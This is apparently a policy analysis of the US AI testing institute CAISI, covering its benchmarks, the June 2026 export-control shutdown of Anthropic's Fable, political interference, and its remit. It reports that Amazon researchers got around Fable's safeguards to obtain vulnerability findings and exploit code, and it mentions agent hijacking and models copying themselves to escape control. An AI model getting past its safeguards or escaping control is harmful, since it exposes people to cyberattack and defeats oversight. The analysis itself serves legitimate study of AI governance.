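| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
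| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

CAISI combined the scores using a method that psychologists use for exams. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of five subject areas equal weight.

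On CAISI's published scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 has an even chance at a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results put it level with models two months old. The difference came partly from the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 did nearly as well as its American rivals on widely used public benchmarks, but much worse on PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, which are not public. A developer can train a model on public questions, even by accident.

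Readers may suspect an American agency of picking tests that a Chinese product would fail. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which is a good safeguard against choosing them by result, though they could still favour the skills that American companies train for. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. In an earlier evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models behind on cost as well as performance and security.

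The evaluation could not affect the release, because the weights were already public. Power over American developers would not have helped either. The evaluation is useful to agencies and companies deciding which model to use.

### What the tests changed

The US institute is not publicly known to have stopped or delayed a release under its voluntary agreements. This is weak evidence that it never influenced one, because most of its more than 40 evaluations are unpublished and a developer that fixed a problem before launch would have little reason to announce it.

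At least one finding did change a product. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. In some circumstances an attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day, and a regulator could hardly have got them fixed sooner.

But OpenAI had a strong reason to fix a flaw that endangered its own customers. It is harder for voluntary testing to work when the remedy is expensive, such as holding back a finished model while competitors release theirs, because the developer has to weigh its own loss against a risk that falls mostly on other people. The institute's published evaluations include no case of a developer accepting such a loss.

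### How Mythos and Fable went offline

In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it released Mythos 5, again for trusted partners, and Fable 5, a public version of the same underlying model with strong safeguards.

By then, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had notified the government of the release several times and the government had not objected.

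Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of the safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) reported in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials.

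The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m., did not explain the threat, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused and that the administration had acted reluctantly.

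Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m.

Opinions differ on how dangerous the Amazon finding was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the exploit. The company was defending its own product, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, also told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion.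 According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, however, the report convinced officials that other jailbreaks would soon give access to Fable's more dangerous abilities.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models.

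### Who tested and who decided

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, is part of Commerce but separate from NIST. In July the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reported that when a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that assessment was CAISI's job.

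Transformer described a much smaller role for CAISI. It reported that the centre seemed to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which depended instead on Bessent, Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. Lutnick was apparently less important. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, said that Trump approved the decision.

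Both accounts could be true if CAISI supplied an assessment and others decided how to act on it. The government did not publish the letter or its reasons at the time, so outsiders could not check whether CAISI had found Fable too dangerous to export.

CAISI had a clearer role in ending the episode. After the shutdown, its director, Chris Fall, held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, and its researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reported their view accurately, it supports lifting the controls but gives little support for imposing them. This is the clearest known case of CAISI's testing contributing to a release decision, and it came after another part of Commerce had used compulsion.

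### The export-control power

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The process is fast because so few people have to agree. Kessler said the letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications usually go through.

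Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence where a product might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties.

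Both grounds are open to challenge. The law firm pointed out that the bureau had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Anthropic's customers use its models remotely and never receive the weights. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought it lacked that power. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government over its loss of access, while Anthropic chose to negotiate.

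Export law is also a poor tool for keeping a dangerous model off the market, because it controls which people and countries receive a product, not whether the product is safe for Americans to use. The order shut Fable down in the United States only because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) noted that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect citizenship data. A developer that could check nationality might keep selling the model to Americans under the same order.

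### How voluntary the testing is now

Since June, American developers have had a stronger reason to cooperate. Trump's order of 2 June set up voluntary reviews, and ten days later the government restricted a model that the developer had shown it in advance. Kessler then told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate voluntarily.

A person familiar with the matter told Axios the result was a "de-facto licensing regime". R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that the directive amounted to the mandatory preclearance that the June order had ruled out, with even less process. OpenAI's experience gives this reading some support. At the government's request, the company released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Gold reported that it also objected to the approach as unsustainable.

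Anthropic promised the government more than it had before: earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the evaluators, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and Anthropic had long argued for stronger oversight, so the threat may not explain all of it. But Anthropic had just lost its two best models for more than two weeks, so it was hardly negotiating freely.

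Yet the government still had no published rule linking a test result to a consequence. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. A developer can't tell which score on a CAISI test would lead to a letter, and a good score may not prevent one. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

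### Purchasing, state laws and the September pact

Federal purchasing could give CAISI's tests more predictable consequences. In March 2026 the centre agreed to support USAi, the platform through which the General Services Administration (GSA) offers AI tools to federal workers. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes USAi as partly a "centralized procurement toolbox". According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI is to provide guidelines for assessing systems before agencies deploy them and tools for measuring their performance afterwards.

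The agreement could help agencies make better-informed purchases, but the announcements do not require a product to get a passing score before it can be sold to them. GSA said its goal was to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely, so it has reasons not to reject many products. The government has also used its buying power without any test. In February 2026, Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract terms for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

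State laws go further because they apply whether or not a developer sells to the government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. The framework must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so NIST's documents can become part of a legal duty. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

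These duties mostly require disclosure. A state could also write a NIST test into law, as Virginia did for police face recognition, once NIST has a stable test for frontier models. For now, the Illinois audits look like the most promising opening for NIST, since auditors will need methods and NIST publishes them.

In late September 2026, the White House announced a voluntary safety pact with AI companies alongside the order on "super intelligence". Anyone monitoring the pact depends largely on what the companies agree to reveal. CAISSI could check some promises through its testing agreements, but those are voluntary too. Breaking a promise made in the pact is not in itself an offence, but the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act if a company deceived its customers about keeping one, which would give the pact a little legal force.

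### The choice of NIST or the missing statute

The Fable episode weakens the view that the United States lacked enforcement because it housed the institute in NIST. The commerce secretary oversees both NIST and the export-control bureau. When Lutnick wanted to restrict a model, he used the bureau's powers, so NIST's lack of them did not stop him.

The episode also shows that even an experienced regulator is limited when Congress has not given it the right power. The bureau has licensing officers, penalties and decades of experience, but it had to apply a law about foreign access to a question about safeguards. Moving CAISI into the bureau would not have given either group clear authority over domestic releases. Britain's institute is in a ministry and also lacks clear authority over releases.

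The missing statute explains most of the weakness, but the choice of NIST may also affect whether anyone acts on a test result. Transformer observed that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. If CAISI's evaluators had worked in the same office as the people who write export letters, their findings might have carried more weight than a call from Amazon's chief executive. That is speculative, because the decision involved the Treasury, the White House and the president, who could have overruled or ignored evaluators in any department.

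A statute could remove much of this uncertainty even if NIST remained the host. It could specify which models developers must submit, what counts as an unacceptable result, who decides, and how a company can appeal. NIST would need to do only the testing.

### Candour, speed and the risk of withdrawal

Defenders of voluntary access argue that companies tell a scientific partner more than they would tell a regulator. The May 2026 agreements lend this some support. A model without safeguards is among the most sensitive things a developer has, and the companies supplied such models to an agency that could not punish them for what it found.

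That argument was stronger before June, because information a developer gives CAISI may now reach officials who can restrict its product the same day. The threat of restriction may lead developers to give more access to their models but be less candid about them. For example, a developer can give evaluators every model they ask for and still not mention a weakness its own staff found.

Speed is a better argument for voluntary access. Agencies can sign a memorandum without rule-making, and NIST drafted the 2026 agreements to leave room for rapid changes in AI. Biden's compulsory reporting rule was still unfinished after nearly fifteen months. Kessler told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

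However, a law could guarantee access and leave the details of the tests to evaluators. Without one, a developer can withdraw when testing matters most, for example when it suspects that its new model will do badly. The White House has already interrupted the British institute's access for 17 days. The US institute is less exposed to interference from foreign governments, but a developer can withdraw from its tests just as easily. One possible model is the law on building collapses, which requires people who hold evidence to hand it over but prevents NIST's report from being used against them in a lawsuit for damages.

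## Political events of 2025 and 2026: how independent the US institute has been

Developers can withhold a model from the institute, but politicians have more power over it because they control its staff, leadership and website. The second Trump administration has severely tested the idea that a measurement agency's reputation for neutrality protects an institute from politicians. The administration announced some of its decisions about the institute, and anonymous officials told reporters about much of the rest.

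### The staff cuts of February 2025

On 19 February 2025 Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 people at NIST, roughly one in seven of its staff. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) explained that the institute was especially exposed because the cuts targeted probationary employees, usually people in their first year in a federal job. The institute was so new that most of its staff were still on probation. It also had nobody senior to argue for it, because Elizabeth Kelly had announced her departure two weeks earlier and NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had left at the start of the year.

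These were press reports of a plan, and neither NIST nor the Commerce Department answered Meyer's questions about it. The institute survived, and by August 2026 it had more staff than in 2024, so any staff losses were temporary.

The staff cuts are poor evidence of interference with the institute's findings. They were part of a government-wide campaign led by Elon Musk's "efficiency" team, which chose whom to cut by length of service, not by what they had tested. Musk's conflict of interest as the owner of xAI, an AI company that had stayed out of the institute's consortium, explains little because the campaign reached so many agencies. Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing a few weeks before the cuts.

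The episode suggests that placing a new unit in an old agency does not make the unit's staff secure. NIST was almost 124 years old, but the people in its AI institute had the job security of recent recruits.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the institute, by then called CAISI. Within days it gave the job to Chris Fall, who had headed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) said the department had changed its mind while Burns was still going through onboarding.

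The official gave no reason. According to Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year*, the administration pushed Burns out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. The timing makes this believable, since Trump had told agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. A more innocent explanation is that the department worried about a former employee overseeing tests of Anthropic's products, but his employment history was no secret when the department picked him, and the same objection would rule out many of the people qualified for the job.

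Fall resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce spokesperson told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would be acting head of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but in early November the post was still vacant.

NIST had no permanent director between Locascio's departure and Raman's swearing-in on 30 June. When the White House began to intervene in CAISI's work in the spring of 2026, the agency therefore had nobody in a position to defend its tests in public, as the bureau's director had been during the AD-X2 affair in 1953.

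### The deleted announcement

CAISI's notice of 5 May about its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared within days. NIST still lists the institute's news from the months before, including the agreement with the General Services Administration and the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, but not this notice. Microsoft left its own announcement online.

Unnamed sources told Gold that the White House asked for the deletion because the notice would conflict with an executive order Trump was planning to sign. They said the White House then told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay away from meetings with other agencies. If that is accurate, the ban on meetings did more harm than the deletion, because an institute without legal powers has influence only if someone who has those powers listens to its results.

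### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the White House's published text covers frontier models and divides the work among officials.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They had to consult the National Cyber Director (a White House post), the president's science adviser, and the commerce secretary "through" the director of NIST. The benchmark was to have a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model".

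The director of the NSA sets that threshold and so in effect decides which models the arrangement covers. The director must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and other defence officials. NIST may advise on how to build the test, but the order gives it no role in setting the threshold. The order does not mention CAISI.

The same group of agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

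Ropes & Gray, a law firm, described the NSA as leading the group and called this a significant choice. The order names no leader and lists the Treasury first, but the firm is right that the most important decision belongs to an intelligence agency. The firm also identified a drawback. Because the criteria are classified, a developer may not know beforehand whether its model will count, and the public can't comment on them as it can on a draft from NIST. Companies outside the United States may be reluctant to hand a model to an American signals intelligence agency. A civilian measurement agency could have avoided these problems, at least for the unclassified part of the work.

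The 2026 order changed less than it appears to, because Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had also given classified cyber tests to the NSA. But the memorandum named the institute as developers' main contact, whereas the order has developers of covered models deal with "the Federal Government" without specifying which agency. The order applies only to cyber capabilities, so it did not formally affect the institute's work on biological and chemical weapons.

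NIST was in a similar position with the Dual_EC_DRBG random-number generator, when it deferred to the NSA on a technical question it should have judged for itself. Under the 2026 order, NIST has less occasion to defer because it does not make the decision.

The order also left NIST out of a planned clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the Treasury had 30 days to form in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, an initiative with much the same purpose. NDTV noted that the Commerce Department was taking part but CAISI was not.

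Rivalry among officials may explain much of this. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a small circle that included Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, who had been receptive to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's fears about what Anthropic's Mythos could do to the financial system. It also reported a clash between Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. An office of 30 people with a new director was likely to lose influence in such a contest, even if nobody objected to its findings.

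### What stopped in June and what resumed

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the story. CAISI was to keep testing and share the results inside government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. In a statement to the Journal, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston did not deny any of this and described the president's AI agenda as a "whole-of-government effort".

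The institute's own news page shows that it continued to publish research, although an Associated Press report that ABC News carried on 8 November stated that the institute "has stopped publishing its research".

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Open-weight model from Z.ai, a Chinese company |
| 23 July, updated 12 August | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British institute | Model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company |
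| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's next model |
| October | Guide to incidents during training and evaluation | Advice to developers, issued with the NSA and CISA |
| 24 November | Draft guide to measuring uplift | Test methods |

The first assessment, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), came 38 days after the Journal's story. The institute judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Overall, it was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released seven months before the assessment. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Anthropic staff, gives the date of the third assessment. The October guide also has a notice from NSA (2026), so the institute was working openly with other agencies on that occasion at least.

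The July assessment does not explain why publication resumed. The pause may have been short, or it may never have applied to foreign models. In the second case, the institute had no reports on American models to release and just needed a few weeks to finish one on a Chinese model.

All three assessments are of Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. The two institutes gave the American figure as a group average, so it doesn't show how any one company's model performed. They ran the American models with safeguards switched off, which suggests that the institutes still had privileged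 access to these models and were choosing, or had orders, not to report on them separately.

The institute has not published a full assessment of an American model since the June instruction, so a narrower version of the Associated Press's claim is correct. But the last such reports on its news page date from the end of 2024, when Biden was still president. Under Trump, the institute's full public evaluations have been of Chinese models, as the administration requested in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The lack of reports on American models therefore probably reflects a policy that began in 2025, which the June instruction can at most have made stricter. Company confidentiality is a weaker explanation, since the institute had published a report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under an agreement with Anthropic.

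The institute's published results show no obvious sign that anyone distorted them. The administration wants American companies to win and would welcome findings that Chinese models are behind, but the institute also reported that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, and that Kimi K3 had completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor of Z.ai, reached a similarly worrying conclusion from their own tests. A harder test of the institute's independence would be whether it published a bad result for an American product that the White House was promoting. The public has not seen such a result and cannot know whether the institute has found one.

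### The unpublished framework

CBS News reported in September 2026 that the administration had finalised the voluntary testing framework in August, roughly on the order's timetable, but had not published it. People familiar with the matter told Gold in August that developers did not know exactly which types of model the government would review. A White House official replied that the administration was still working with industry to put the framework into effect.

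Secrecy about the benchmark is easy to defend, because publishing the cyber tests would help developers train for them and might help attackers. The reason for keeping the division of labour secret is less clear. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the institute runs the tests, supplies methods to the NSA or only receives the results.

In August, Representative Ro Khanna of California wrote to Lutnick about the lack of a permanent director. According to the Associated Press, members of Congress also wanted to know why the reports on models had stopped. Two assessments had come out in July, so that question made sense only if it was about American models.

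### The Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn, after the September order on terminology, the White House added another body above the institute. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reported the announcement of this task force of senior officials. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump also made responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government. One of its vice-chairs, Emil Michael, is a defence undersecretary.

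According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. It has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks on infrastructure, biosecurity, and what it calls "model control and accountability". It did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, jailbreaks and other incidents.

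Much of this is close to what the institute already does. It tests for cyber and biological risks, and its October guide covers incidents. NIST's director is not one of the force's four leaders. The force could still use the institute as its technical staff, since a committee of officials can't run evaluations itself. But people with intelligence and defence responsibilities, who are used to keeping results secret, would then decide what to test and what to disclose.

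The institute's leaders have taken a sterner tone towards companies than the order did, warning that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. They have no new legal power to enforce this, but the export controls on Fable in June gave developers a reason to take the warning seriously.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House. Reuters repeated the main points in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce for comment. The three officials, whose names are not public, were to report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser. A White House official said poor coordination with Commerce had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration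 makes decisions on AI.

A senior Commerce official added that six months earlier, or around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the institute. If so, the White House did not have to seize control of the institute, because the secretary responsible for NIST had offered to share it.

In November, the Associated Press cited two former officials who said that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. This account agrees with the earlier one on the direction of the change but not on the details, since the earlier one described moving three people and this one describes a whole office reporting to a second authority. They may describe two stages of the same plan.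 Publicly, the institute is still part of NIST, whose name was on the draft guide of 24 November.

The informal reporting line makes it harder to hold the institute to account. It leaves no document for Congress and the press to read, as a president's written order moving an office would, and outsiders cannot tell who approved or rejected a particular report.

The arrangement also depends heavily on individuals. About five weeks after the plan became public, the Pentagon's chief information officer replaced Cairncross (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*). Cairncross was one of the two people the officials were to report to, and he left before the arrangement was official.

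### Influence and the risk of altered findings

A reasonable argument for moving the institute closer to the president is that its tests of Fable seem to have had little effect on the decision to restrict the model in June. An evaluator present for the decision could have questioned how serious Amazon's jailbreak was. If Gold's sources are right, the ban on attending meetings had made this almost impossible.

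Some people told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could also make the institute more prominent and perhaps better funded. The White House can request more money from Congress, and its support would make it harder for others to cut the institute. But Congress sets the budget, and in November the annual allocation was still $10 million. Britain's experience is mildly encouraging, since its institute has been close to successive prime ministers and has much more money.

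Critics fear that officials will alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has yet shown that a finding was altered, but officials could also favor the industry without changing any results, by choosing which model to test first, holding back a report until a product has launched, or releasing results only for foreign competitors. The institute's publications since 2025 resemble the last of these, although this may have been policy from the start and not a response to any particular result.

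The White House also has an interest in what the institute finds. In September it signed a voluntary accord with the chief executives of AI companies, and Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing". A report that one of those companies had released a dangerous model would embarrass both the company and the president, so an official who has to defend the accord is a poor choice to decide whether to publish such a report.

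A government institute can have influence and still publish its findings. Britain's institute advises the prime minister and publishes tests of named American models, including GPT-5.5. The US institute is close to political leaders and secretive, and so far there is much better evidence of its secrecy than of any gain in influence.

### Companies and funders

An institute also has to be independent of the companies it tests. The most visible link between them is the consortium, whose members help develop NIST's guidelines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Apple and Meta had all joined by early 2024. A developer could use its membership to favour tests on which its own models do well. This risk is limited because the consortium has hundreds of members and NIST publishes its drafts for comment, so rivals and critics can object to a slanted method. But few members know as much about frontier models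 as the developers do, and an objection from someone who has never had access to such a model may not carry much weight.

The institute's dependence on companies for access to their models is the more serious weakness, because an evaluator who wants to see a company's next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one. The best evidence against this worry is that Anthropic kept sharing its models after a joint British and American report exposed Claude's weak safeguards in November 2024. That is encouraging, but it is only one case. The institute has published nothing comparable about an American company since Trump took office, so there has been no later chance to see how a developer would react.

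The companies want the institute to be stronger. OpenAI called for this in early June 2026, and according to Gold, much of the industry believes the institute should be the government's natural point of contact. A sceptic would say that companies prefer a tester that cannot punish them. After the events of June, they also had reason to prefer one technical office to a group of competing officials, some of whom could take a product off the market in an afternoon.

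People also move between the institute and the AI companies. Burns had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Paul Christiano, the institute's former senior technical adviser, had been a senior researcher at OpenAI. So few people can do this work that an institute would have trouble running tests if it refused to hire from the companies. The host agency makes little difference here, because Britain's institute has recruited from the same companies.

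Questions about private funders arose before the institute had tested any models. In December 2023 six members of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to Locascio about NIST's plans to pay outside organisations to do research for the institute. They complained that they had seen no sign of a competition for the money, and warned that much AI safety research had not gone through proper peer review and that its papers tended to cite one another. Politico reported that the intended partner was the RAND Corporation, a think tank. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy's main donor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic.

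The worry was that a donor could shape a public agency's agenda by paying for the experts the agency relies on. It had some basis, although funding research on a danger does not necessarily make a foundation wrong about it. NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process and had not decided anything. The ordinary checks on a federal agency seem to have worked in this case. A committee that oversees NIST heard about the plan, objected in writing, and got a reply before any money was known to have changed hands. An informal reporting line to the White House gives the same committee much less to examine.

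### Whether another host would have resisted

NIST gave the institute little visible protection. It did not keep the May announcement online and, if the reports are accurate, did not refuse the instruction to stop publishing. But this is a reason against housing the institute in a measurement agency only if another agency would have protected it better under the same president.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is a good comparison because it is a scientific agency with thousands of staff and a Senate-confirmed director. In August 2025 the White House dismissed its director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took the job. Michigan Public (2025) quoted a spokesman who said she was not "aligned with" the president's agenda, while her lawyers said she was targeted for standing up for science. Several other CDC leaders resigned, but this did not get her reinstated,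 whereas the threat of resignations had helped save the bureau's director in 1953.

Earlier that month Trump had dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. This is probably the closest parallel to a measurement agency delivering an unwelcome result. The bureau is older than NIST and has strict rules to keep politicians away from its numbers, but its reputation for neutrality did not prevent her dismissal.

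The institute would not have been safer in an intelligence agency. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* that in June 2026 the acting Director of National Intelligence removed about 50 career and political staff within days, and that the deputy director was forced out. The number removed was larger than the institute's entire staff of about 30.

Independent regulators have stronger legal protection than the institute, but that protection has weakened. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the statute allows removal only for specific faults such as neglect of duty. That September the Supreme Court let him keep one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, out of office while it considered the case. The Federal Reserve was harder to control. When Trump tried to dismiss Governor Lisa Cook in August 2025,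 the courts let her stay while she fought the decision. The Federal Reserve also funds itself instead of depending on annual appropriations. No one has seriously proposed a comparable status for an office of 30 evaluators.

Housing the institute in one of the Energy Department's contractor-run laboratories might have protected it a little, since the 2025 dismissals of probationary federal workers would not have directly affected the laboratory's staff. But the department would still have controlled the contract, the budget and the release of any report, and the president can dismiss the energy secretary just as he can dismiss Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

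A different host inside the executive branch would therefore probably have given way too. Congress could make interference harder by writing the institute and a duty to publish into law, which several bills would do in part. In the meantime, NIST's habit of dating its assessments and listing them publicly has been a modest advantage, because it let outsiders establish that publication resumed on 17 July and that every model assessed since then was Chinese. There would probably have been no such list if the work had moved to the NSA in June.

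## Published work and remits: attention to catastrophic risk

NIST's public list of the institute's work also helps test the claim that a measurement agency neglects catastrophic risks. If the claim is right, the institute should have written little under either president about dangers that are hard to measure, above all loss of human control over AI systems. An institute with a similar task but a different host should have written more about these dangers.

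### What the institutes had to study

The US institute began with a broad remit. In May 2024 ANSI, the private body that coordinates American voluntary standards, published a notice titled *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. It described the institute's field as AI safety "across the spectrum of risks", including risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In October 2024 Biden's memorandum named four areas for the institute's unclassified tests: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy.

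The current remit essentially dates from June 2025. NIST lists the first three of those areas, but not autonomy, as examples of the "demonstrable risks" the institute should focus on. Autonomy was the most closely related of the four to loss of control, because a system must be able to act without human direction before it can escape human control.

The wording still leaves the institute some discretion, because the three risks are only examples. A demonstrable risk is presumably one that evaluators can show in a test, such as an agent copying itself to another computer during an experiment. The gradual loss of control over a company's AI systems would be much harder to demonstrate before it happened. The remit includes "covert, malicious behavior", but only in the systems of foreign adversaries, where suspicion usually falls on the developer rather than the model.

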